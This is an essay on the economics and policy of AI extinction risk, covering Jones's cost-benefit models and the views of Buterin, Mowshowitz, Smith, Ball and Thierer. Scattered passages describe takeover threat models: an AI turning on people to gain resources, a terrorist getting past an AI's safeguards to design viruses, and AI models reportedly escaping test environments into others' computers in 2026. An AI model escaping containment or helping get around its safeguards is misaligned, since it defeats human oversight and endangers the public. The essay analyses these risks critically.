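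Economists often assume that the returns to consumption diminish faster than under log utility. They measure the speed with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. If the coefficient is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before, and if it is 3, each adds a quarter as much.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of AI | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total chance of extinction |
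|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The drop is so steep because well-being has a ceiling whenever the coefficient is above 1. With a coefficient of 2 and Jones's other numbers, the average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that infinite wealth could provide, and so shouldn't risk much for more money. In a talk on the paper, Jones said that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV, and wondered whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people.

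Jones says the 1% annual risk is "completely made up", and the result is very sensitive to it. At 2% a year, the first year of AI brings a loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so society should never start, even under log utility. The threshold is 1.67%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years comes to a little over 1% a year, while 20% within ten years would be about 2.2%, so two people who both take the danger seriously could fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The result also depends on the value placed on life. In his later paper, Jones puts consumption at $56,000, which lowers the value of a year of life to about 4.5 years' consumption. Log utility would then justify about five years of AI even at a 2% risk.

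People would also disagree because some are richer than others. With a coefficient of 2, anyone who consumes over 57% more than the average American should refuse the 1% gamble from the outset. Someone who consumes half the average should start the gamble even at a risk of nearly 4% a year. Jones concludes that, in general, poor people have more reason to gamble on AI than rich people, which is awkward for any government that has to choose one policy for both.

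Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). When the coefficient is above 1, their social planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more, and the amount depends heavily on the growth rate. They also model a danger that increases as AI produces more. Without efforts to reduce it, extinction is eventually certain, and faster growth brings it sooner.

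### Longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model adds the possibility that an AI capable of 10% growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. In this model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the highest probability of extinction worth accepting rather than assuming one. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or, in the extreme case, becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half.

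| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a cautious society, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite wealth, because extra years don't have diminishing returns as extra money does. Life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 years to 200. Because Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, this is equivalent to a gain from 50 years to about 67. A person who accepts a 25% chance of losing 67 years still expects 50, so longer life alone justifies a risk of about 25%, and faster growth raises the acceptable risk further. To the individual, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad, so only the total risk matters.

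When Jones gives future generations more weight by discounting the future much less, the acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from permanently faster population growth, since the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

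These figures are the best argument in Jones's work for pressing ahead, and they fit Amodei's hope that AI will cure most major diseases. But the only choices in the model are to accept the risk now or never have the cures. Jones concedes that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. If a ten-year delay cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 5%, most people would gain from waiting, although those who died in the meantime would not. He has also suggested that we could focus on narrow AI for medical research, which might produce many of the cures without superintelligence.

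Jones points out another limitation of his method, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population because each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is much worse, because nobody would be left to recover or have children. If they are right, all the figures in the table should be lower.

### How much to spend on making AI safer

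Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much it is worth paying to reduce the danger. At $10 million per life, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, the payment comes to around 5% of GDP a year. At the same value per life, the lives of Americans alone are worth about $3,400 trillion, more than five times the value Posner put on all of humanity.

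Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic, when the death rate from Covid was about 0.3%. Many AI experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones claims only that a country has already given up that much to avoid a risk of this size, not that 4% was the right amount. The comparison is loose, since people could see Covid killing their neighbors and knew fairly soon how deadly it was.

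Willingness to pay is only an upper limit on what is worth spending, because the money might not reduce the risk much. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next ten years. He also assumes that half of that risk cannot be removed and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Counting only people alive today, he finds that optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When he changes one assumption at a time, the figure ranges from 5.9%, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if society also values one future generation as large as the present one.

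Because he is unsure of these inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The chance of extinction, for instance, ranged from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the rest, where the danger was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look much too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending a year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per person and, in the main case, lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. Yet the model's recommended spending over the decade is more than one and a half years' GDP. This seems to be because the model compares ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, and so counts only about a tenth of the cost.

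If one counts the whole cost and changes nothing else, the best amount to spend against a 1% risk is zero. The 15.8% is instead the best amount for a 10% risk, and 8.3% is best for a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. So his conclusion holds if one accepts those estimates, but not at the much lower risk he assumed in order to be conservative.

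In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP on the problem, or more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years that would cost each person about $8,500. The spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. Whether a precaution can work is the fourth condition that recurs across the exceptions. Jones has no data on whether the spending could reduce the risk by that much.

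Jones doesn't expect AI companies to slow down on their own. Each can reason that the others will race regardless, and that it is safer than they are, so it may as well race too. He suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, and spending the revenue on safety research.

### Waiting, testing and harm that nobody can undo

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build their model around the possibility of learning more before deciding, which Jones leaves out. Each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If the technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever come.

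The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. In the paper's example, society initially believes there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors that have adopted the technology could not abandon it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

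Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large compared with what it produces. They assume that the harm increases with the technology's power, so faster growth means a worse disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them. If the damage is relatively small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

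Their planner is risk-neutral and maximizes expected value. She is still cautious, because an irreversible step would prevent her from acting on what she learns later. Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle rests on the same idea, but in their model it follows from cost-benefit analysis alone.

The model fits extinction less well than it fits harms such as disinformation, because it assumes that the economy survives the disaster and that people can still decide which sectors to rescue. It also lowers the estimated probability of a disaster with each year that passes without one. With these numbers, the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years. That drop would be too large if AI became far more capable every year, since the safety of a weak system is poor evidence about the safety of a strong one.

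In this model, society learns by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where society learns only by using the technology, which makes the prospect of learning a reason to adopt AI sooner. Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. A regulator who cannot learn should allow it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. A regulator who can try it for the first period and withdraw it if it does damage should accept a chance of up to 40%, because the trial might reveal that it is safe.

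If adoption of AI can't be reversed, the result depends on what the regulator initially believed. An optimist, who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere at once, should hold back in case the early signs are bad. A pessimist, who would otherwise reject it, may have reason to allow a little adoption to learn whether it is harmful. If laboratories can discover the harm without a public release, the case for early adoption disappears. In the 2024 opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans called for small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

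Gans had in mind harms like misinformation and lost jobs, which are hard to study in a laboratory. He notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern a future artificial general intelligence, and he doesn't say whether his argument extends to it. The argument can't extend that far if the first sign of harm is the catastrophe itself, but it might if smaller accidents come first, as when AI models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. Those escapes happened during testing, which supports the view that at least some of the learning can take place before release.

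In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro (UCLA), Rebelo (Northwestern) and Teles (Banco de Portugal) assume that developers are more optimistic than society about whether a system is safe to release, and that regulators cannot see what developers really believe. They first consider taxes, which economists often prefer to direct controls. A tax on actual damage fails because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases the system anyway. A tax charged in advance would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who would therefore pretend to be worried.

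They propose that the regulator require a test on a limited number of users whenever the uncertainty is large, then approve the system or order its withdrawal. This gives the best outcome without anyone having to know the developer's beliefs. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary example of limited testing. Their argument is stronger for very large harms, because a company can't pay damages beyond what it owns.

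When a release is irreversible, the rule is simpler and stricter. The regulator should allow a system only if its expected benefits already exceed its expected harms. Guerreiro and colleagues mention this case only briefly, but it is the one that applies to extinction. The rule amounts to requiring approval in advance, which supporters of permissionless innovation most want to avoid, and Guerreiro and colleagues derive it solely from expected harms and benefits.

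### Invented probabilities and extreme tails

The obvious objection to this approach is that the probabilities are invented. Phillips-Robins (2022), who defends cost-benefit analysis against the precautionary principle, examines this objection and two related problems in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI written before Jones's papers appeared. He quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who think that giving probabilities for pandemics, nuclear annihilation or subjection to robots misleads everyone, and that people can talk about such things "only in terms of stories".

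Sunstein rejected Milton Friedman's reply that policymakers act on some probability whether or not they admit it, but Phillips-Robins accepts it. He more or less grants that these implicit estimates may be bad, but thinks the solution is to improve them, since the same fallible people come up with rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

A second problem is fat tails. Extreme values almost never occur in a quantity with thin tails, such as human height, but they are more common in stock prices. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was about 50%, while the expected maximum under a normal distribution with the same average and spread would be about 16%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the tail of possible disasters is fat enough, the expected loss can be infinite, and society should then spend almost everything it has on prevention. Extinction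 limits the loss, but how much to spend then depends on exactly where the analyst sets that limit.

Jones largely avoids this problem when weighing disaster, because his models treat death as a finite loss whose value is inferred from ordinary behavior. But it arises when he weighs the benefits. Under log utility, infinite consumption is infinitely good, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a risk-aversion coefficient above 1, which keeps the benefit finite. That seems reasonable, but it means he chose the assumption partly because he disliked what the alternative implied.

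The last problem is what philosophers call fanaticism, where a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Posner discussed the suggestion that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet" that would crush the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, the mere suggestion could be a reason to ban the accelerator. Phillips-Robins answers that extravagant claims deserve very low probabilities, sometimes so low that the expected loss shrinks as the claimed disaster grows. He would also require agencies to support any such calculation with an argument that makes sense without the numbers.

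This objection has little force against Jones, because he considers risks of 1% rather than one in a trillion and gives future generations no weight in his main spending estimate. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis warrants much more spending to guard against catastrophes, even if one rejects the view that the far future should dominate policy.

The criticism that the numbers are invented is harder to answer. Jones varies them in his simulations, but he also had to invent the ranges. His second model is more honest because it reports the highest acceptable probability instead of assuming one, but a government still has to decide whether the real risk is above or below it. Knowing the probability would not settle everything either. With the annual risk fixed at 1%, the acceptable total risk falls from 33% to 4% when the coefficient of risk aversion, which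 describes how much people value money, rises from 1 to 2.

Jones told Gilson that he can't say what the right amount of spending is, only that it is far more than anyone spends now. We can test this without estimating the chance of extinction by working backwards from the cost, as Posner did. Jones considers $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, easy to justify. That is about $280 per American, and if a life is valued at $10 million, it is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 35,000. A government that declines to spend it is acting as if the money would reduce the risk by less than that.

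## Vitalik Buterin, Zvi Mowshowitz and Noah Smith: for innovation in general, with AI as the exception

Jones and the other economists measure AI risk the same way as the risk of road accidents. Vitalik Buterin, Zvi Mowshowitz and Noah Smith normally side with people who want technology to move faster, but they think AI may be a different kind of thing. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, say outright that AI is different. Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter *Noahpinion*, does not, so including him here is an inference from what he has written since early 2026.

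### Buterin on the cost of delay

Buterin published his case in November 2023, in an essay on techno-optimism that responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Much of it is about the harm done by delay. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that the world wars and the Spanish flu appear as only small dips in the trend, and Buterin thinks that delaying such progress for even a decade would be extremely harmful. He considers the US Food and Drug Administration far too slow to approve drugs. He also complains that bioethicists too often treat 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a late treatment as a statistic.

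Buterin also argues that technology usually turns out well because each generation of it fixes the problems caused by the last, as happened with London's smog and the hole in the ozone layer. Unlike Andreessen, he credits these fixes to treaties, public pressure and research funding, and doubts that markets would have made them unprompted. But the theory only works if people survive the first problem, and his examples are all harms that built up over years.

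Buterin grants that pessimists about telephones, contraception and the printing press were wrong on balance, but he puts AI in a much smaller category because he sees it as a new type of mind that could overtake ours. The others in that category are the origin of life, the rise of multicellular organisms, humans surpassing monkeys and perhaps the Industrial Revolution.

Buterin expects that even a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave islands of civilization to rebuild. A superintelligent AI that turned on people might leave no survivors, and he doubts that even Mars would be safe. An AI might turn on people because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and security, and people use resources it could take and threaten its security. He admits that this is speculative and that long chains of reasoning deserve suspicion. He concludes that the argument merits at least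 a little worry because it has survived a decade of scrutiny. That conclusion is surprisingly mild given that he put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%. By August 2025 his figure was 12%.

### Defensive technology, then a pause button

Buterin fears the people who might control AI almost as much as he fears AI itself. If software can watch and manage a whole population, a few hundred people, or even five, could control a country indefinitely. A precaution that hands AI to one trusted body could therefore itself cause a catastrophe. In polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred delaying AI by ten years for everyone to giving one company, government or international body a monopoly.

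Buterin prefers to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power, which he calls d/acc, for decentralized and defensive acceleration. If AI tried to take over, it might hack computers, release a plague or turn people against one another. Better software security, clean indoor air, fast vaccines and tools for checking claims would make each of these harder. They would be useful even if AI never became dangerous, so the case for them hardly depends on treating AI as an exception.

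Critics concerned about AI safety replied that this might work if superintelligence were 50 years away, but that it might be only six. In his follow-up essay *d/acc* (January 2025), Buterin called this the most compelling argument against him. He admitted that he had offered no real plan for slowing dangerous AI, and set out the regulation he would support if the risk were high and time were short.

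Buterin's first choice for regulating AI is legal liability, because it doesn't require lawmakers to guess which technology will matter. He criticized SB 1047 for relying on the cost of training a model, a measure already going out of date when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for $6 million. He would make users liable, since they decide what an AI does, and also the companies that build or offer it, since most users could not pay for a catastrophe. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. Liability would do little about armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

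If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would authorize either all the chips or none, so nobody could shut down one country's chips while keeping another's running, or quietly exempt an army. The scheme would not cover consumer devices.

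Buterin argues that the switch would place little burden on developers until someone used it. That makes it the kind of option that Sunstein's irreversible-harm principle recommends securing. But it is a stronger measure than it looks, because the chips need all three signatures and any one of the bodies could stop them by doing nothing. Developers would in effect need new permission every week to keep going, which is close to the opposite of permissionless innovation.

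The all-or-nothing design also creates a problem for d/acc. A pause would switch off the data centers used to design vaccines and find security holes along with those used to train dangerous models, so it would slow the defenses it was meant to allow time for. The time gained would also be limited. Buterin expects that whatever runs on a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later, and he calls both liability and the pause button stopgaps.

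In late 2026, Buterin disagreed with others who fear extinction from AI over a proposal known as Plan C, under which safety-minded laboratories would gain a lead over less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. He objected that this would centralize decisions about AI and breed mistrust among the laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*. He wanted broader access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also wanted cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*. I doubt that these positions are all consistent, since a pause on industrial chips would not affect the models that people already run at home.

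### Mowshowitz and the single dial

Mowshowitz built much of his readership during the pandemic with weekly posts on Covid, many of which attacked the Food and Drug Administration. He criticized its handling of the drug Paxlovid, for example. Pfizer stopped enrolling patients in its trial in November 2021 because the drug was working so well, but the agency took almost seven more weeks to authorize it, while more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid. Mowshowitz also founded Balsa Research, a small non-profit that campaigns against the Jones Act, a 1920 law that requires goods shipped between American ports to travel on American-built ships.

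In *The Dial of Progress*, a June 2023 essay, Mowshowitz tried to explain why so many people who agreed with him about rules on housing, medicine and energy disagreed with him about AI. They seemed to believe that society has a single dial for progress, already set much too low, and that any concession to caution turns it down everywhere. Mowshowitz thinks people can and must treat AI separately. But the fear has some basis, since supporters of the precautionary principle have extended it well beyond the fields where it began.

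He treats AI separately because earlier inventions were tools. People remained the most capable beings around, so they could notice and correct mistakes. Minds more capable than ours would remove that safeguard, even if they were not hostile. If AIs ran companies and armies better than people could, anyone who handed over control would beat anyone who refused, and people might lose control of the future through a series of decisions that each looked sensible. By September 2025 he put the chance of doom at 70%. Hardly any of the societies in Jones's second model would accept a risk that high, however large the benefits.

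Mowshowitz would still leave most AI unregulated. He has criticized bills that regulate everyday uses, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire, on much the same grounds as he criticizes drug regulators. He wants governments to focus on the few companies that train the most powerful models, to know about the largest training runs, and to be able to stop them if necessary. He read SB 1047 line by line and supported it.

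### What changed Smith's mind

Smith did not at first treat AI as an exception. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he called himself "very anti-doomer in general" because he thought exaggerated risks distract society from real ones. He made two arguments about large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

He first argued that chatbots were not the general intelligence people had been worrying about. In his view, they could talk well but could not plan, reason or act, even though we assume that anyone who talks well can do those things too. They produced text when someone asked for it and did nothing in between.

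He then considered possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and killer robots, and found no plausible way for a chatbot to bring any of them about. He argued that a chatbot might explain how to make a weapon, but only by repeating what a determined person could find with a search engine. It might also talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots already do that, so he thought the remedy was to secure the weapons.

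Smith allowed that a more general AI might kill everyone, but he saw no sign that language models had brought one closer. A reader commented that hardly anyone in AI safety feared the chatbots of 2023, and that people in the field were worried about what the next systems could do. The reader was right, because Smith had assessed the chatbots then available and the danger lay in later systems.

Smith remained fairly relaxed about superintelligence until the end of 2025. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) compared people guessing about superintelligence to ants five million years ago guessing what humans would do to their anthills. He then expected a superintelligence to coexist peacefully with us. Two months later, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) wrote that humanity's destiny was mostly outside its control, and readers asked what had happened.

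Smith wrote in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had changed his view partly because his pet rabbit had been ill and he was in a bad mood. His more substantive reason was that in 2023 he had overlooked how a model that writes code can act in the world without persuading anybody. Code is also a language, and it is easier to learn than English in one respect, because a program can be run to see whether it works. By early 2026, models were writing whole programs with little human help.

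This opened routes to catastrophe that Smith had previously ruled out. In one, AI writes the software for tractors and food-processing plants, people forget how to program, and the software stops working. He worries less about this one because many AIs compete, and another could probably repair what one had broken.

In the scenario he fears most, a terrorist gets around an AI's safeguards and has it design 100 viruses, each ten times as contagious as Covid and fatal in 90% of cases. The AI then hacks into automated laboratories, which make and release the viruses. In 2023 he had answered concerns about bioweapons by saying that a chatbot was no better than a search engine. By 2026 he was citing a test of practical laboratory troubleshooting in which virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialties and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. That is a good reason to drop his earlier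 answer, because a search engine can't tell someone why their experiment failed.

The rest of the scenario is much less certain. Smith doesn't know whether it is possible. He asked GPT-5.2, and its answer put extinction by this route as less likely than a collapse of civilization, though not impossible, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence either way. His economic argument is better. He argues that wherever data is plentiful, results are easy to check and there are no physical obstacles, it will eventually cost too much to keep people involved, and a laboratory that insists on human supervision will lose to one that doesn't. Mowshowitz has the same worry about companies and armies.

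Smith thus came to treat AI as an exception mainly because of what people might do with it. He still thought an army of robots unlikely in the near future. He also expected any AI that could run the physical economy by itself to see that cooperation would serve it better than genocide, reasoning that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. But he likens a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native Americans, which counts against his argument because the settlers belonged to the richer societies.

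By March 2026 he was making fun of the industry. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagined a company whose microwaves cook dinner perfectly, paralyze the whole family, and carry a 2% to 25% chance of something worse. In September, days after Coxon's resignation, Smith (2026) wrote in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that skeptics, and China, needed to be "properly scared". He noted that researchers had been resigning with similar warnings since 2023, and that the average estimate of doom in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was between 15% and 20%. That average is well above the median, so a minority with very high estimates must have pulled it up. Smith said the researchers might or might not be right.

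In February he made two modest requests, that people protect farm software against disruption and that governments take AI-designed viruses much more seriously. Scaring China is a bigger ambition, and it bears on a question Sunstein left open about what to do about catastrophic risk without a Chinese agreement.

### Dean Ball: some catastrophes, and lighter measures

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, falls between these three and the critics who make no exception for AI. In February 2024 he criticized the first draft of SB 1047 for applying the precautionary principle to all AI development, and warned that it would effectively outlaw new open-source models. Buterin later rejected the claim about open source because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt. Legislators added those thresholds after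 Ball wrote, so both may have been right about the version they read. Ball also argued, more fundamentally, that the law should regulate what people do with a model rather than the model itself.

Yet Ball accepts that some catastrophic risks are real, above all that people will use AI to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In October 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety that year, proposed in *Time* that leading developers disclose what their newest systems can do, publish the goals they train those systems to follow, explain why they think the systems are safe, and protect employees who report dangers. Kokotajlo considers an AI catastrophe more likely than not, but Ball does not. They could agree on the proposals because openness takes little effort and would help show whose view of the risk is right.

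In 2025 Ball worked in the White House and helped draft its AI Action Plan, which called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. This requirement would hinder a terrorist like the one Smith imagines and impose little burden, but it would help less if the AI hacked the laboratories directly.

That spring Ball had also proposed that private bodies, licensed by the government, certify developers who volunteered for inspection. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Buterin would rely on the threat of such lawsuits to make developers careful, while Ball would give up much of that threat in exchange for inspections.

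Ball argued against a ban on superintelligence in a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark in late 2025. His positions suggest that his exception covers catastrophic misuse, for which he supports targeted measures, but not an AI takeover.

### Every generation thinks its technology is the exception

People have said before that this time was different, and Buterin himself gives a good example. Writers have predicted since 1798 that population growth would outrun the Earth's resources, and in the 1970s a new version of the argument helped inspire China's one-child policy and mass forced sterilization in India. The predictions failed, and the precautions did terrible harm. The people who made these predictions presumably also knew about earlier false alarms and thought they had better evidence.

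Buterin answers that the history of tools is a poor guide to a new type of mind. This assumes that AI is a new type of mind, which the other side disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, compare it to electricity. The events of the summer of 2026 support Buterin somewhat, because AI broke out of a test environment and into other people's computers, which electricity cannot do. But a system that can act on its own may still be unable to overpower anyone.

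Mowshowitz's answer is more convincing because he explains why the record is good. People made mistakes with every major technology and then corrected them. If that is the reason, the record is reassuring only while we can still correct mistakes, however we classify AI. His opponents can reply that we still can, since OpenAI and Anthropic discovered and disclosed the break-ins.

Smith has not answered the objection directly, but his change of mind is some evidence against it. If fear of new technology were only a habit, he should have felt it when ChatGPT appeared and drew wide attention. He dismissed the danger then and became worried three years later, over a specific ability he could describe. Ball gives the objection more weight than the others do, and his disclosure rules would at least produce evidence on whether AI is an exception.

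The record is also limited because no generation can look back on a technology that killed everyone, so survivors will always find that earlier alarms about extinction were false. Even taken at face value, a clean record proves less than it seems to. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from past trials, the probability that the next invention is harmful after *n* harmless ones is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 8% after 10 inventions and 1% after 98. The formula initially assumes that every possible probability is equally likely, much like the assumption Sunstein rejects, so these figures are not estimates of the danger from AI. But few inventions before nuclear weapons could plausibly have killed everyone, so the relevant record is very short.

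The population scare works better as an argument about which precautions to choose. Nobody could undo the sterilizations after the forecast failed. If fears about AI turn out to be equally mistaken, governments could repeal a disclosure rule or turn the chips back on, though a pause might still have led to deaths.

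## Adam Thierer: autonomous weapons inside the exception, superintelligence outside

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and the author of *Permissionless Innovation*, criticizes the precautionary principle but makes an exception for catastrophe. He has listed the conditions for that exception, which few other critics have done. He says that autonomous weapons fall within it. In his main study of superintelligence, he rejects bans and pauses, which suggests that he places superintelligence outside the exception, but he doesn't say that it fails his conditions.

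### What "or" does to the test

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) reserved the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Whether AI extinction qualifies depends on how "or" is read. If one condition is enough, extinction easily qualifies, since it would be catastrophic, irreversible and fatal to everyone. If a harm must meet all six, extinction does not qualify, because few people think it highly probable and most of those who fear it expect it to be years away.

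Both readings of the exception have problems. If a harm had to meet only one condition, governments could impose extreme controls on cars, which no supporter of permissionless innovation wants, because crashes are highly probable and threaten life and limb. But if a harm must meet every condition, the exception covers almost nothing. The precautionary principle is about harms that nobody has yet proven, and a government facing a probable and immediate catastrophe can justify acting by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without an exception.

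The earlier wording suggests the strict reading, in which a harm must meet every condition. In the book's 2016 edition (Mercatus Center at George Mason University), Thierer allowed precaution against "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm", with no "or". A table beneath adds high probability as a fifth condition and lists improbable, intangible, distant, reversible and trivial harms as generally not meriting precaution. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* also uses "and", summarizing the rule as covering technologies that "could have irreversible, immediate, and catastrophic consequences", although "could" means that a possibility is enough. But three pages after the original test, Thierer used "or", writing of "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic outcomes".

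In practice, Thierer doesn't insist on every condition of his test. In 2016 he gave uranium and bazookas as obvious things to restrict, though a bazooka is very dangerous to people nearby but not catastrophic for society. In 2022 he thought that some police uses of profiling algorithms might already meet the test, though the harm they do is neither catastrophic in scale nor always irreversible.

The authorities he cites set even looser conditions for precaution. He takes the idea of an "anti-catastrophe principle" from Sunstein, whose version covers dangers of unknown probability. He also quotes the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who would allow precaution when irreversible damage is imminent "and/or" when scientists know too little about the causes to agree, and the second condition fits AI rather well.

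Thierer objects to precaution mainly because it stops people from learning by trial and error. He wrote in 2016 that the question is whether the possible harm is so catastrophic that trial and error can't be allowed to continue. By that standard, a credible threat of extinction belongs inside the exception if anything does.

The table applies the six conditions to both cases. Thierer has not published such a comparison, so most entries are interpretations of his test rather than his own verdicts.

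| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Extinction by superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | Yes, armies already use drones | Disputed, and most estimates are well below 50% |
| Immediate | Yes | Disputed |
| Tangible | Yes | Yes, in the sense of physical harm |
| Irreversible | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic | Yes, on a large scale | Yes |
| Threatens life and limb | Yes | Yes |

### Where he drew the line in 2023

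Thierer (2023) applied the exception in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a few months after the pause letter. He wrote that everyone would agree the risks from "killer robots" are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and that some degree of precautionary regulation might be necessary. He joined the three conditions with "and" and did not discuss probability.

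Extinction by superintelligence is irreversible and catastrophic by definition. It is also tangible, which Thierer's book explains as physical, in contrast to psychic harms. If meeting these three conditions is enough to place autonomous weapons inside the exception, it should be enough for superintelligence too.

Thierer reaches a different conclusion partly because he changes what he means by "tangible". In the book he applies the word to harms, but in the study, a page after the verdict on weapons, he applies it to drones, which he calls "tangible and trackable", unlike computer code. He then calls superintelligence a "far more open-ended and ambitious challenge" while discussing proposals to govern it worldwide. He means that it is harder to regulate than a drone, which may be true but has no bearing on whether it could kill everyone.

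Thierer places autonomous weapons inside the exception, but he recommends much the same measures for them as for AI in general. He favors international norms, narrow export controls and, above all, constant talks, on the model of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. He doubts that a ban would work. Russia had already said it would not comply, and the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel were opposed. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, stayed out of the 1997 treaty against land mines. He also mentions scholars who think robots could make war less bloody by striking more precisely than frightened soldiers do.

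### How improbable is improbable enough?

On the strict reading, the first test extinction fails is probability. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks this kind of reasoning gets risk management backwards, because the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price (2023) made this argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which criticized the editors of *Nature* for telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and doesn't mention Thierer. But the principle applies even more directly to Thierer's table, in which a highly improbable harm generally doesn't merit precaution, with no allowance for its size.

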